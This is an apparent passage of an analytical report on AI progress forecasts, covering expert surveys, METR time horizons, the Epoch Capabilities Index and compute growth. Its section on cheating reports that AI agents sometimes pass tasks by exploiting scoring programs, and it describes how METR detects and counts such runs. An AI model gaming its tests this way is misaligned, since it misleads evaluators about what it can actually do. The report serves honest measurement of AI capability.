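The lower probabilities show the same pattern. In 2023 the researchers' combined forecast gave a 10% chance of machines doing all tasks by 2027, but didn't reach 10% for all occupations until 2037.

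AI Impacts sends most of its questions to a random subset of respondents, so a difference this large is unlikely to come from one question reaching more cautious people. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so big, though they think the definitions and phrasing may explain part of it. Perhaps "every task" makes people think of exam questions and computer code, while "every occupation" makes them think of a plumber or a judge, but the survey can't show whether that is the reason.

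In December 2024, researchers expected machines to be able to do every task by 2042, but not every job until 2098. Averaging the two dates gives 2070, which isn't a forecast for either question. The size of the recent shift also depends on the wording. Between the 2022 and 2024 surveys, the date for tasks moved about 17 years earlier and the date for occupations moved 66 years earlier. Because both dates moved earlier, the direction of the shift is much better supported than any single date.

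AI Impacts also varies how it asks for the date. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gave some researchers a probability and asked for the year, and gave others a year and asked for the probability. The group found in its early surveys that such choices affected the answers, and it has kept the different versions so that readers can see how much.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

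The Forecasting Research Institute puts new questions to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) every month. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The survey defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. The system may cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

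The Institute asked how likely it is that most LEAP panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

Saying that LEAP's experts expect AGI by 2050 overstates their confidence, because that date leaves out the one-in-five chance that the panel won't recognise AGI this century. With that chance included, their forecast implies about a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, with even odds in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they come from multiplying medians from two separate questions.

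The definition matters here too. A footnote to the Institute's summary describes a harder test, in which AI must beat the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The tenth-best accountant out of a hundred may be much worse than the best. LEAP's definition is easier to meet than the one in AI Impacts' question about all tasks in two respects, since it excludes physical work and allows AI to cost more than people do, yet its date is later. The two surveys had different respondents, and LEAP's milestone also requires a majority of panellists to agree that AI has reached it, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the definition.

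LEAP also asked when AI would be able to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time, based on METR's time horizon measure. The median forecast was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. For the end of 2026, the median forecasts of the time horizon were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The best system was at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours. That was already above the public's forecast for the end of the year and close to the other two, with more than seven months left.

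The experts' two answers also imply, oddly, that the trend will continue until the end of 2026 and then slow to about a quarter of its speed. If the time horizon grows from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours in December, it doubles about every seven months, in line with METR's long-run estimate. Reaching eight hours in 2030 would then require a doubling only about every two and a half years. Each figure is a median, so no single expert necessarily holds both views.

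The panel's forecasts of AI's wider impact on society have risen slightly. LEAP measures this impact with the statistician Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. For 2040, experts give AI a 35% chance of reaching level 8, 24% of reaching level 9 and 11% of reaching level 10. Among people who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the average expert forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the average superforecaster's from 7.50 to 7.89.

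All these medians hide a lot of disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that differences between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. For example, the 2025 panel estimated the chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more and another quarter at 30% or less, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

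### Three speeds of progress

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) separated the speed of AI progress from its effects on the American economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average.

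Respondents divided their probability among three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. In the moderate one, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs of up to five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and shortens years of research to months or days. An ability counted only if AI could do the task as cheaply and reliably as people do today.

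Economists gave slow progress a 38.6% chance, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14.0%. AI experts gave slow progress almost the same chance, according to a summary of the study by the technology writer Wladawsky-Berger (2026).

| Group | Chance of the slow scenario | Yearly GDP growth, 2045–49 | The same, if AI progress is rapid | 10th to 90th percentile, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
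| Economists | 39% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| AI experts | 38% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3% to 9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 45% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| General public | 41% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5% to 7.1% |

The growth forecasts for the moderate scenario fall between the second and third columns of figures. Rapid progress raises the economists' growth forecast for 2025–29 only from 2.5% to 3.3%. If progress is rapid, they expect the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and they attribute about half of that fall to AI.

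The slow scenario was the slowest option offered, so people who expected AI to stall had to choose it too. Its 39% is therefore not a forecast of stagnation, since it covers everyone from people who expected steady progress to people who expected almost none.

Most economists who accept rapid AI progress still don't expect the economy to take off. Karger and colleagues found that experts' long-run disagreement was more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon such AI would exist. Knowing when AGI will arrive is therefore of limited use in predicting growth.

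A few people gave forecasts far from the medians. One superforecaster, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, gave rapid progress a 49% chance and slow progress 3%. He forecast economic growth of 32% a year from 2030 to 2050, which would make the economy more than 250 times as large, compared with about 1.6 times as large at 2.5% a year.

### Who answers, and how old the answers are

AI Impacts took about 21 months to publish its latest answers, so the 2042 date that someone reads in late 2026 reflects what respondents thought in December 2024, before many new models came out. LEAP publishes much faster, but even before its survey closed, the Mythos result already accounted for most of the progress it forecast for 2026.

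Low response rates are a more familiar complaint. Only 15% of the researchers invited to AI Impacts' 2023 survey took part, and one reader of the results objected that those who don't worry about AI may have ignored the invitation. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, that the group paid respondents, and that 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. It also cites an analysis of 199 surveys suggesting that a response rate of about 10% is normal for an invitation list this long.

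That reply is more convincing on whether worried people dominated the sample than on the dates. People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were only 84% as likely as average to respond, and they expected high-level machine intelligence earlier, so their underrepresentation made the combined date a bit too late. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds people to survey. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than people at those companies. A sample with more company researchers would therefore probably give earlier dates, though it would also include more people with a financial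 interest in the answer.

Karger and colleagues had a harder time recruiting. Of the 4,866 experts they contacted, 147 (3%) finished the survey. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, and only two came from the study's list of well-known economists. The researchers reweighted the responses for experience and region, which made little difference to the main results. Reweighting can't correct for differences in opinion between experts who agreed to an eight-hour survey and otherwise similar experts who declined.

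In a newer poll, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report, 22% thought AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and another 19% within three to five. Yet 52% of the same researchers thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, so some of them must expect one soon. Cybernews defined AGI as matching a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, a much lower bar than outperforming professionals in every non-physical occupation. The sample was also small, so the poll is poor evidence that opinion has swung since the spring.

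AI researchers understand the systems but rarely practise forecasting, while superforecasters have more forecasting practice but less knowledge of AI. In the 2022 tournament, neither group was clearly more accurate overall. Superforecasters also don't consistently expect slower progress than experts now. In Karger's study, they gave slow progress a higher probability than the economists and AI experts did, but in LEAP, their forecast date for AI completing eight-hour software tasks was two years earlier than the experts'.

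An early LEAP question gave panellists slow, moderate and rapid scenarios and asked them to predict how a panel would judge AI's progress. Comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* objected that the write-up treated these predictions as the panellists' own probabilities for the scenarios. A person can be certain that 30% of a panel will choose the slow scenario without thinking there is a 30% chance of slow progress. The Institute agreed and revised both the report and the post. Karger's scenario question also depended on what an expert panel would conclude, so its probabilities have some of the same ambiguity.

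The forecasting company Good Judgment made a different complaint about LEAP's fifth wave, which asked when AI would beat superforecasters on the Institute's own benchmark. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues that the Institute's blog post made superforecasters sound bullish about AI when the full report was more nuanced. Good Judgment is hardly neutral, since its business depends on superforecasters, but it has a point that a blog post is a bad place to learn what a panel thinks.

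### Trends against panels

Scott Alexander, whose median for AGI is 2034, starts from measured trends instead of a poll. He argues in Astral Codex Ten that AI is already clever enough, in a sense, for most knowledge work, but is held back because it gets confused, makes things up, lacks initiative and misunderstands its situation. He takes METR's time horizon as a sign of how quickly AI is overcoming these faults.

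The case for trusting such trends over panels is strongest for regularly measured quantities. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat an algorithm that extended the current trend. The LEAP experts' forecast of 2030 for eight-hour tasks looks likely to fail in the same way. METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes in May 2026, which is less than one and a half doublings short of eight hours. AI would reach eight hours in about October 2026 at four months per doubling, or about February 2027 at seven months. Anyone who expects it to take until 2030 needs a reason to think progress will slow sharply and almost at once.

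Panels have also kept moving their forecasts earlier. If researchers can predict that they will give an earlier date in the next survey, they should give it now. However, four surveys are too few to prove a bias, and the all-tasks date moved by only two years in the first six. Most of the later change could be a reasonable response to ChatGPT, which hardly anyone had foreseen.

Trends are less helpful for forecasting AGI itself, because a forecaster must first decide what level of a measured quantity would amount to AGI. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the original version of the AI Futures Project's model used METR's time horizon to estimate when AI could replace a company's human programmers. Even that required a judgement about how long the tasks would have to be. Going from software to every non-physical occupation requires a much bigger judgement, and METR's graph doesn't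 help with it.

Alexander gives several reasons why the trend might not continue. There is less training data from the best human experts than from average ones, so the top of the human range may be the hardest to reach. AI may also need to learn continuously, in a way that writing notes to itself can't replace. He also expects a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028. He gives a 25% chance that AGI will arrive after 2045, partly to allow for informed people who disagree with him.

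The trend is the better guide to a measured ability over the next year or two, and LEAP's experts seem to have given it too little weight. For AGI, the panel's spread from 2039 to 2065 is more useful than its median because it at least reflects how little anyone knows about how AI will progress from software tasks to whole occupations.

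## What the trends in measured ability show

Many forecasters start from METR's graph of time horizons, the trend that LEAP's experts seem to have given too little weight. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project has called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". People constantly repost the graph on X, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers, though METR itself makes much more modest claims about it.

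### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times how quickly they can finish a set of tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a task's length is usually the geometric mean of the successful completion times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours. Where METR lacks reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or the times its testers took while checking the task.

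Each task is self-contained, and a program can check the result. In a typical long task, someone debugs a complex system where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to a person who remembers what they have already tried. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one.

METR then connects an AI model to software that lets it use tools, and has it attempt each task six times. Models usually fail more often as tasks get longer. METR fits a logistic curve to this decline, using the logarithm of human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* also describes. A step from one hour to two therefore counts the same as a step from eight hours to sixteen. The curve is equivalent to a short formula:

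odds of success = (*h* / *t*)<sup>*k*</sup>

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and *k* is how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the odds of success are one to one, a 50% chance. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the odds are four to one.

METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model on its chart in May 2026, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. If 16 hours were exact, *k* would be about 0.84, and on the same curve the model would have a 64% chance of completing an eight-hour task and a 36% chance of completing a 32-hour one.

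An AI can consistently succeed at some tasks as long as its 50% horizon and consistently fail at others. METR's example is GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours in METR's original tests. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works. When AI agents succeed, they are typically several times faster.

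### From 30 seconds to 12 hours

Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives most of METR's series in round numbers.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
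| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours |

METR has revised these figures several times. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. Its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 4 hours and 50 minutes, the figure given in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), to 5 hours and 20 minutes. In March, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. These changes are small compared with the 180-fold growth in horizons over the 35 months from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, which is a doubling about every 4.7 months.

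METR's estimates of the doubling time depend on the years they cover. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), its original paper, gave the familiar figure of seven months for models since 2019. With the larger task set, METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Most later estimates are about four months. The UK AI Security Institute, for instance, calculated 4.2 months for the 80% horizon in May 2026.

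Those doubling times imply very different growth over a year. Doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by 3.3, doubling every four months multiplies it by 8, and doubling every 89 days multiplies it by 17.

In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimated that time horizons were doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. Greenblatt had thought there were reasonably good arguments for expecting an eight-hour horizon by then, and concluded that progress was somewhat faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps. The essay *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR's January update, estimates that horizons are growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It forecasts a return to the older pace in 2026 or 2027, once companies can no longer rapidly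 raise the share of computing power they spend on reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts.

METR draws an exponential trend because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a particular date. METR also considered an S-shaped curve, which eventually levels off, but rejected it for two reasons. METR had seen no sign of slowing, and the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data would imply very different ceilings. That is a good reason not to estimate a ceiling from this graph, but it doesn't rule one out.

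### How long until a month of work

METR's 50% horizon was 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A working month is about 167 hours, based on a 2,000-hour working year, so reaching it would take 3.8 more doublings. That would happen in January 2027 if the horizon doubles every 89 days, in about May 2027 if it doubles every four months, and in spring 2028 if it doubles every seven months.

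So a forecaster can move the date by about 16 months by choosing which years to fit. A forecaster who fits the data since 2024 assumes that whatever changed around then will last, while one who fits everything since 2019 gives weight to models that could do only a few seconds of work, and has to explain why growth should return to its earlier pace.

The starting point is uncertain too, since METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. The table shows how many months after February 2026 the horizon would reach 167 hours.

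| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | At 89 days each | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 5.1 | 15 months | 20 months | 35 months |
| 12 hours | 3.8 | 11 months | 15 months | 27 months |
| 66 hours | 1.3 | 4 months | 5 months | 9 months |

METR's result for Mythos Preview doesn't show which column is right. Two months after Claude Opus 4.6, the three rates give horizons of about 19, 17 and 15 hours, and METR estimates Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more, with a great deal of uncertainty.

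Even the slowest combination in the table reaches a month-long horizon in January 2029, before LEAP's experts expect AI to do eight-hour tasks at 80% reliability. But that would mean only that an AI can complete half of the month-long software tasks of the kind METR uses, and METR might not find enough such tasks to check.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR doesn't test every important model. In May 2026 it had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers many more models because Epoch AI calculates it from scores on dozens of existing benchmarks.

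Epoch assumes that each model has a single level of capability, *C*, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, *D*, and a steepness, *a*. It then expects the model's score on the benchmark to be

1 / (1 + e<sup>−*a*(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch fits the capabilities, difficulties and steepnesses together, choosing the values that best reproduce all the known scores. Two models can be compared even if they weren't tested on the same benchmark. If an old model and a mid-range one share an easy benchmark, and the mid-range one shares a hard benchmark with a new model, the fit puts all three on one scale. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch fixes them by giving reference models round values, such as 150 for GPT-5.

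On this scale, GPT-4 scores about 126, o1 about 142 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, 167. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch estimated that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. The 17-point gain from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra took 13 months, close to the same rate. The industry's best score therefore sped up once, in 2024, and has grown steadily since. Progress at a single company can follow a different pattern. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, on Anthropic's own version of the index.

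The index also agrees well with METR's graph. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* mentions a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. By that rule, fifteen points a year is three doublings, or one every four months. The slower pace before April 2024, about eight points a year, is one doubling every seven and a half months. These are close to METR's recent and long-run figures, respectively. The rule comes from models that METR has measured, so the match is only partly independent evidence. Still, the match makes it less likely that the faster pace is a quirk of METR's task list.

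### Whether a doubling always means the same thing

A claim that progress is 90% faster requires a scale whose units are all the same size, as degrees Celsius are. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no such scale exists for AI. Benchmark scores, index points and time horizons all measure something related to capability, but any of them could stretch some differences in capability and shrink others. Epoch's units, for example, depend on its assumption that scores follow a particular curve. A different assumption could keep the models in the same order but change the distances between them, which might make the measured speed-up after 2024 larger or smaller.

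Time horizons have units that people understand, but each doubling of the time a task takes a person may not make it harder for an AI by the same amount. METR assumes that difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption with 228 tasks and 26 AIs by letting the line bend. He found that it was almost flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and nearly straight elsewhere, so a model's time horizon can go from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

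If Fithian is right, METR's graph understates how much progress sped up after 2024. Models took most of the period from GPT-4 to o1 to cross the flat stretch, where progress was easier, at a little over six months per doubling. From o1 to Claude Opus 4.6, they doubled about every three and a half months, even though each doubling was harder. The finding could seem to support the pessimists because part of METR's historical growth came on the flat stretch, but growth was slower in that period. It also gives some support to extrapolation, since the line is close to straight above half an hour, though nobody knows whether it stays straight for tasks that last a month.

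### How quickly hard tests fill up

The ARC Prize Foundation released the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in March 2026. It puts a model into small, game-like environments without explaining the rules, and people can solve all of them. The best AI score at release was 0.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September, less than six months after release.

The Foundation also tested GPT-6 Astra that day with software that included OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view, and the model scored 99.9%. The 37-point difference came from the software around the model, and only the lower score is comparable with the earlier ones.

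FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, took a little longer to saturate. The best score was about 5% when the set appeared in July 2025. The technology site QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. It also reported that the model then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

Scores like these exaggerate how sudden the progress is. In Epoch's formula, a benchmark whose problems are all about equally hard has a high steepness *a*, so a modest rise in capability takes a model from nearly zero to nearly full marks. GPT-6 Astra isn't 125 times as capable as the model that scored 0.5%. The results are better evidence of how long low scores last. A forecaster who saw 0.5% in March and inferred that AI was years from solving unfamiliar puzzles would have been wrong by September.

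Time horizons can saturate in practice, even though they were meant to avoid this because a task can always be longer. METR has to find the tasks and pay people to do them, and its supply of tasks ran short in 2026.

### Few long tasks and wide intervals

METR's January task set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14 in the original. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which left little to limit the estimate from above, so the interval extended to 66 hours. METR has since warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. David Rein, one of its researchers, stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

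*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that METR's intervals are too wide to separate models that plainly differ. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4 and was obviously better, yet the intervals for the two overlap substantially. Lee makes the same point about early 2026, when the apparent acceleration could have been real or a statistical artefact.

The noise distorts short comparisons much more than long ones. If only the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 were uncertain, the doubling time since GPT-5, six months earlier, could be anywhere from about six weeks to eight months. The doubling time since GPT-4, almost three years earlier, would be between three and a half and just over five and a half months. So anyone who uses the last two points on the graph to claim that AI progress has doubled or stalled is mostly describing noise, but a doubling time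 of four or five months over three years is much harder to dismiss.

The human times are also uncertain. METR treats each task's length as exactly known, even when only a few people attempted it or nobody succeeded. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through to the results. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If METR overestimates every human time by the same factor, the trend line moves up but its slope stays the same.

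ErnestScribbler could not test for one remaining bias, which is that METR may have given the hardest tasks to its strongest testers. They would have finished faster than the others, making the long tasks look shorter than they should and the newest models' time horizons too low. The true trend would then be steeper than the published one.

### Cheating, faulty tests and leaked answers

AI agents sometimes pass a task by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work. METR searches for this by hand, with keywords, and with other language models, and several people review the suspicious runs before it settles the scores.

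The way METR scores cheating can greatly affect an agent's measured time horizon. Suppose an agent passes 60% of its attempts at four-hour tasks, and cheats in a quarter of those passes. If METR counts the cheating as success, the agent's success rate is above 50%, so its horizon is longer than four hours. If METR counts it as failure, the success rate is 45% and the horizon is shorter than four hours. If METR excludes those attempts, the rate is 53%. None of these figures shows what the agent would have done if it hadn't found the shortcut. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for someone who wants to hand over work, but it may underestimate what the model can do.

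Faulty tests can also hide ability. Forecasters had expected a score of 88% by the end of 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems in the benchmark that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems (16% of the benchmark), had tests that rejected correct solutions. These tests may explain some of the shortfall against the forecast. Epoch found a similar problem in FrontierMath, and its June 2026 revision dealt with errors in 42% of the problems.

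Leaked answers, by contrast, raise scores. OpenAI's audit found that leading models had seen some of the SWE-bench problems during training, so a high score partly measures memory. METR keeps its own tasks private and requires the companies that run open models for it not to retain any data, so leaks are a weaker objection to the time horizon than to public benchmarks. Leaks would distort the trend only if they were getting worse over time, since a constant amount would raise the scores of old and new models alike.

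### Half the time, or nearly always

Few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time, so the 80% horizon is also relevant. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is 5.7 doublings short of a working month. Counting from spring 2026, the 80% horizon would reach that length in the second half of 2027 if it doubles every 89 days, in early 2028 if it doubles every four months, and in the second half of 2029 if it doubles every seven months.

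METR replies that the 50% and 80% trends are very similar, and it expects the same at higher levels of reliability. If so, requiring more reliability delays a milestone by a fixed number of doublings but doesn't change the pace. For Mythos Preview, going from 50% to 80% reliability takes about 2.4 doublings, or less than ten months if each doubling takes four months.

The delay is much longer for 99% reliability. The formula puts Mythos Preview's 99% horizon at about four minutes, almost eight doublings below its 50% horizon, or about two and a half years at the same pace. The four-minute figure is inferred from the shape of the curve, not observed. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require a great many very short tasks, and a few broken tasks would ruin the result. For work where one failure in a hundred is too many, METR's graph provides a growth rate at best.

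### Clean tasks and messy ones

METR's tasks have a clear test of success, which much ordinary work lacks. Lee adds that workplace tasks often depend on other people and that the goal may change halfway through. In its original study, METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the result as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

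How long a task takes also depends on how well the person knows the project. METR compares a model with a new employee or freelancer who has never seen the project, and Naam estimates that someone who knows it may be up to ten times faster. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the estimated success of agents working on the company's own projects rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October on research tasks of two to four hours. The curve for Mythos Preview would predict about 80% for tasks of that length.

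METR's best reply comes from its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which had weaker data but found similar exponential growth, from different starting points, in areas such as self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A field where the horizon is a hundred times shorter than in software is 6.6 doublings behind. If it advances as fast as software does, that means a delay of a little over two years if horizons double every four months, or nearly four years if they double every seven. Self-driving and computer use provide only modest support for assuming the same pace in fields where success is a matter of judgement, because their own results can be checked.

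METR has begun to test judgement directly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) gives METR's latest results for public models, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review report on them. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who expects AI to spread slowly, welcomed the more creative tests and said the weak results on open-ended tasks didn't surprise him.

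These results support the view that progress on checkable tasks is ahead of progress on judgement. They come from only one round of testing, so they can't show how fast judgement is improving. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 was also close to zero in March 2026, but its puzzles have definite solutions, whereas it may take months to learn whether a research direction was a good choice.

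## Models of what drives progress: computing power, research effort and feedback

A forecaster needs some account of why time horizons and index scores have risen to judge whether they will keep rising at their recent pace. Most models of AI progress include two causes. AI companies use more computing power for training each year, and researchers find methods that get more out of it. Effective compute combines the two in one number. If a company has four times as much computing power as last year, and new methods reach the same result with a third of the computation, its effective compute has grown twelvefold.

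Some people expect slower progress because they think one of these inputs will soon run short. Others expect faster progress because AI is starting to do the research that produces better methods.

### How fast the inputs are growing

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects published estimates of the main inputs. Computing power used for training has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, though one Epoch AI estimate is 3.6-fold. Staff numbers at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Most research computing power goes into experiments rather than finished models. In 2024, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing power for final training runs.

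Algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure. It doubles when researchers halve the computation needed for a given result. By 2026, matching GPT-2, a language model from 2019, took about 700 times less training computation, an average efficiency gain of 2.5-fold a year. Other estimates range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. The table combines these estimates with growth of 4.5-fold a year in training compute, the current rate given in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025).

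| What the efficiency estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Time to a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, small models | 1.5-fold | 6.8-fold | 3.6 years |
| Pre-training, largest models | 2.5-fold | 11-fold | 2.9 years |
| Pre-training, 2024 estimate | 3-fold | 13.5-fold | 2.7 years |
| All stages of training, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 16-fold | 2.5 years |
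| All stages of training, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 45-fold | 1.8 years |

Researchers can't directly observe the efficiency of pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They usually estimate how much of a gain in capability came from extra computing power and attribute the rest to better methods. They have had less data for these estimates since 2024, because few reliable figures exist for the computation used to train newer models.

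The transformer improves large models much more than small ones. If most new methods do the same, a company that stops adding computing power will soon gain less from new methods too. Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation for this pattern, that researchers developed methods for large models because they knew large models were coming. If computing power stopped growing, researchers might look for different methods. Historical data can't show which explanation is right, because computing power has never stopped growing.

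### Limits of power, chips and money

The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, more slowly than the computation used in the largest training runs. If both rates continued, the share of the world's chips needed for the largest run would grow by about 36% a year and be ten times as large after a little over seven years. Companies can get more computation from the same chips by training for longer, but some runs already last three months or more.

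Data centres also need electricity, land and permission. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026 and, over three years, of projects worth $85 billion. Money is a more general limit. An expense that starts at 1% of a country's output and triples every year would exceed the whole economy in just over four years. AI companies also rely largely on outside investors, who could change their minds in much less time than it takes to build a power station.

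Text for training models may also run short. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites a projection that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, companies have partly avoided this problem by having models attempt problems and learn from the attempts that succeed. This is harder in biology, where checking an answer may require a slow and expensive experiment.

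These limits would slow growth in computing power well before they stopped it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* assumes that training compute will grow 2.5-fold a year on average over the next decade. That is about a 10,000-fold increase in total, while growth of 4.5-fold a year would give a more than three-million-fold increase.

### What a slowdown would delay

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how such a slowdown would affect METR's time horizons. In their model, a time horizon depends on effective compute, which increases with both computing power and better methods, and the experiments that produce better methods also need computing power. The model implies that if the growth rate of computing power halves, the growth rate of time horizons will eventually halve too.

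Whitfill and colleagues checked part of this with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of models that differ in size but were trained in almost the same way. If the model is right, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. A single slope accounted for about 91% of the variation within the families, or 95% after they adjusted for how well each model's training data matched its size. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, and they don't treat the result as decisive.

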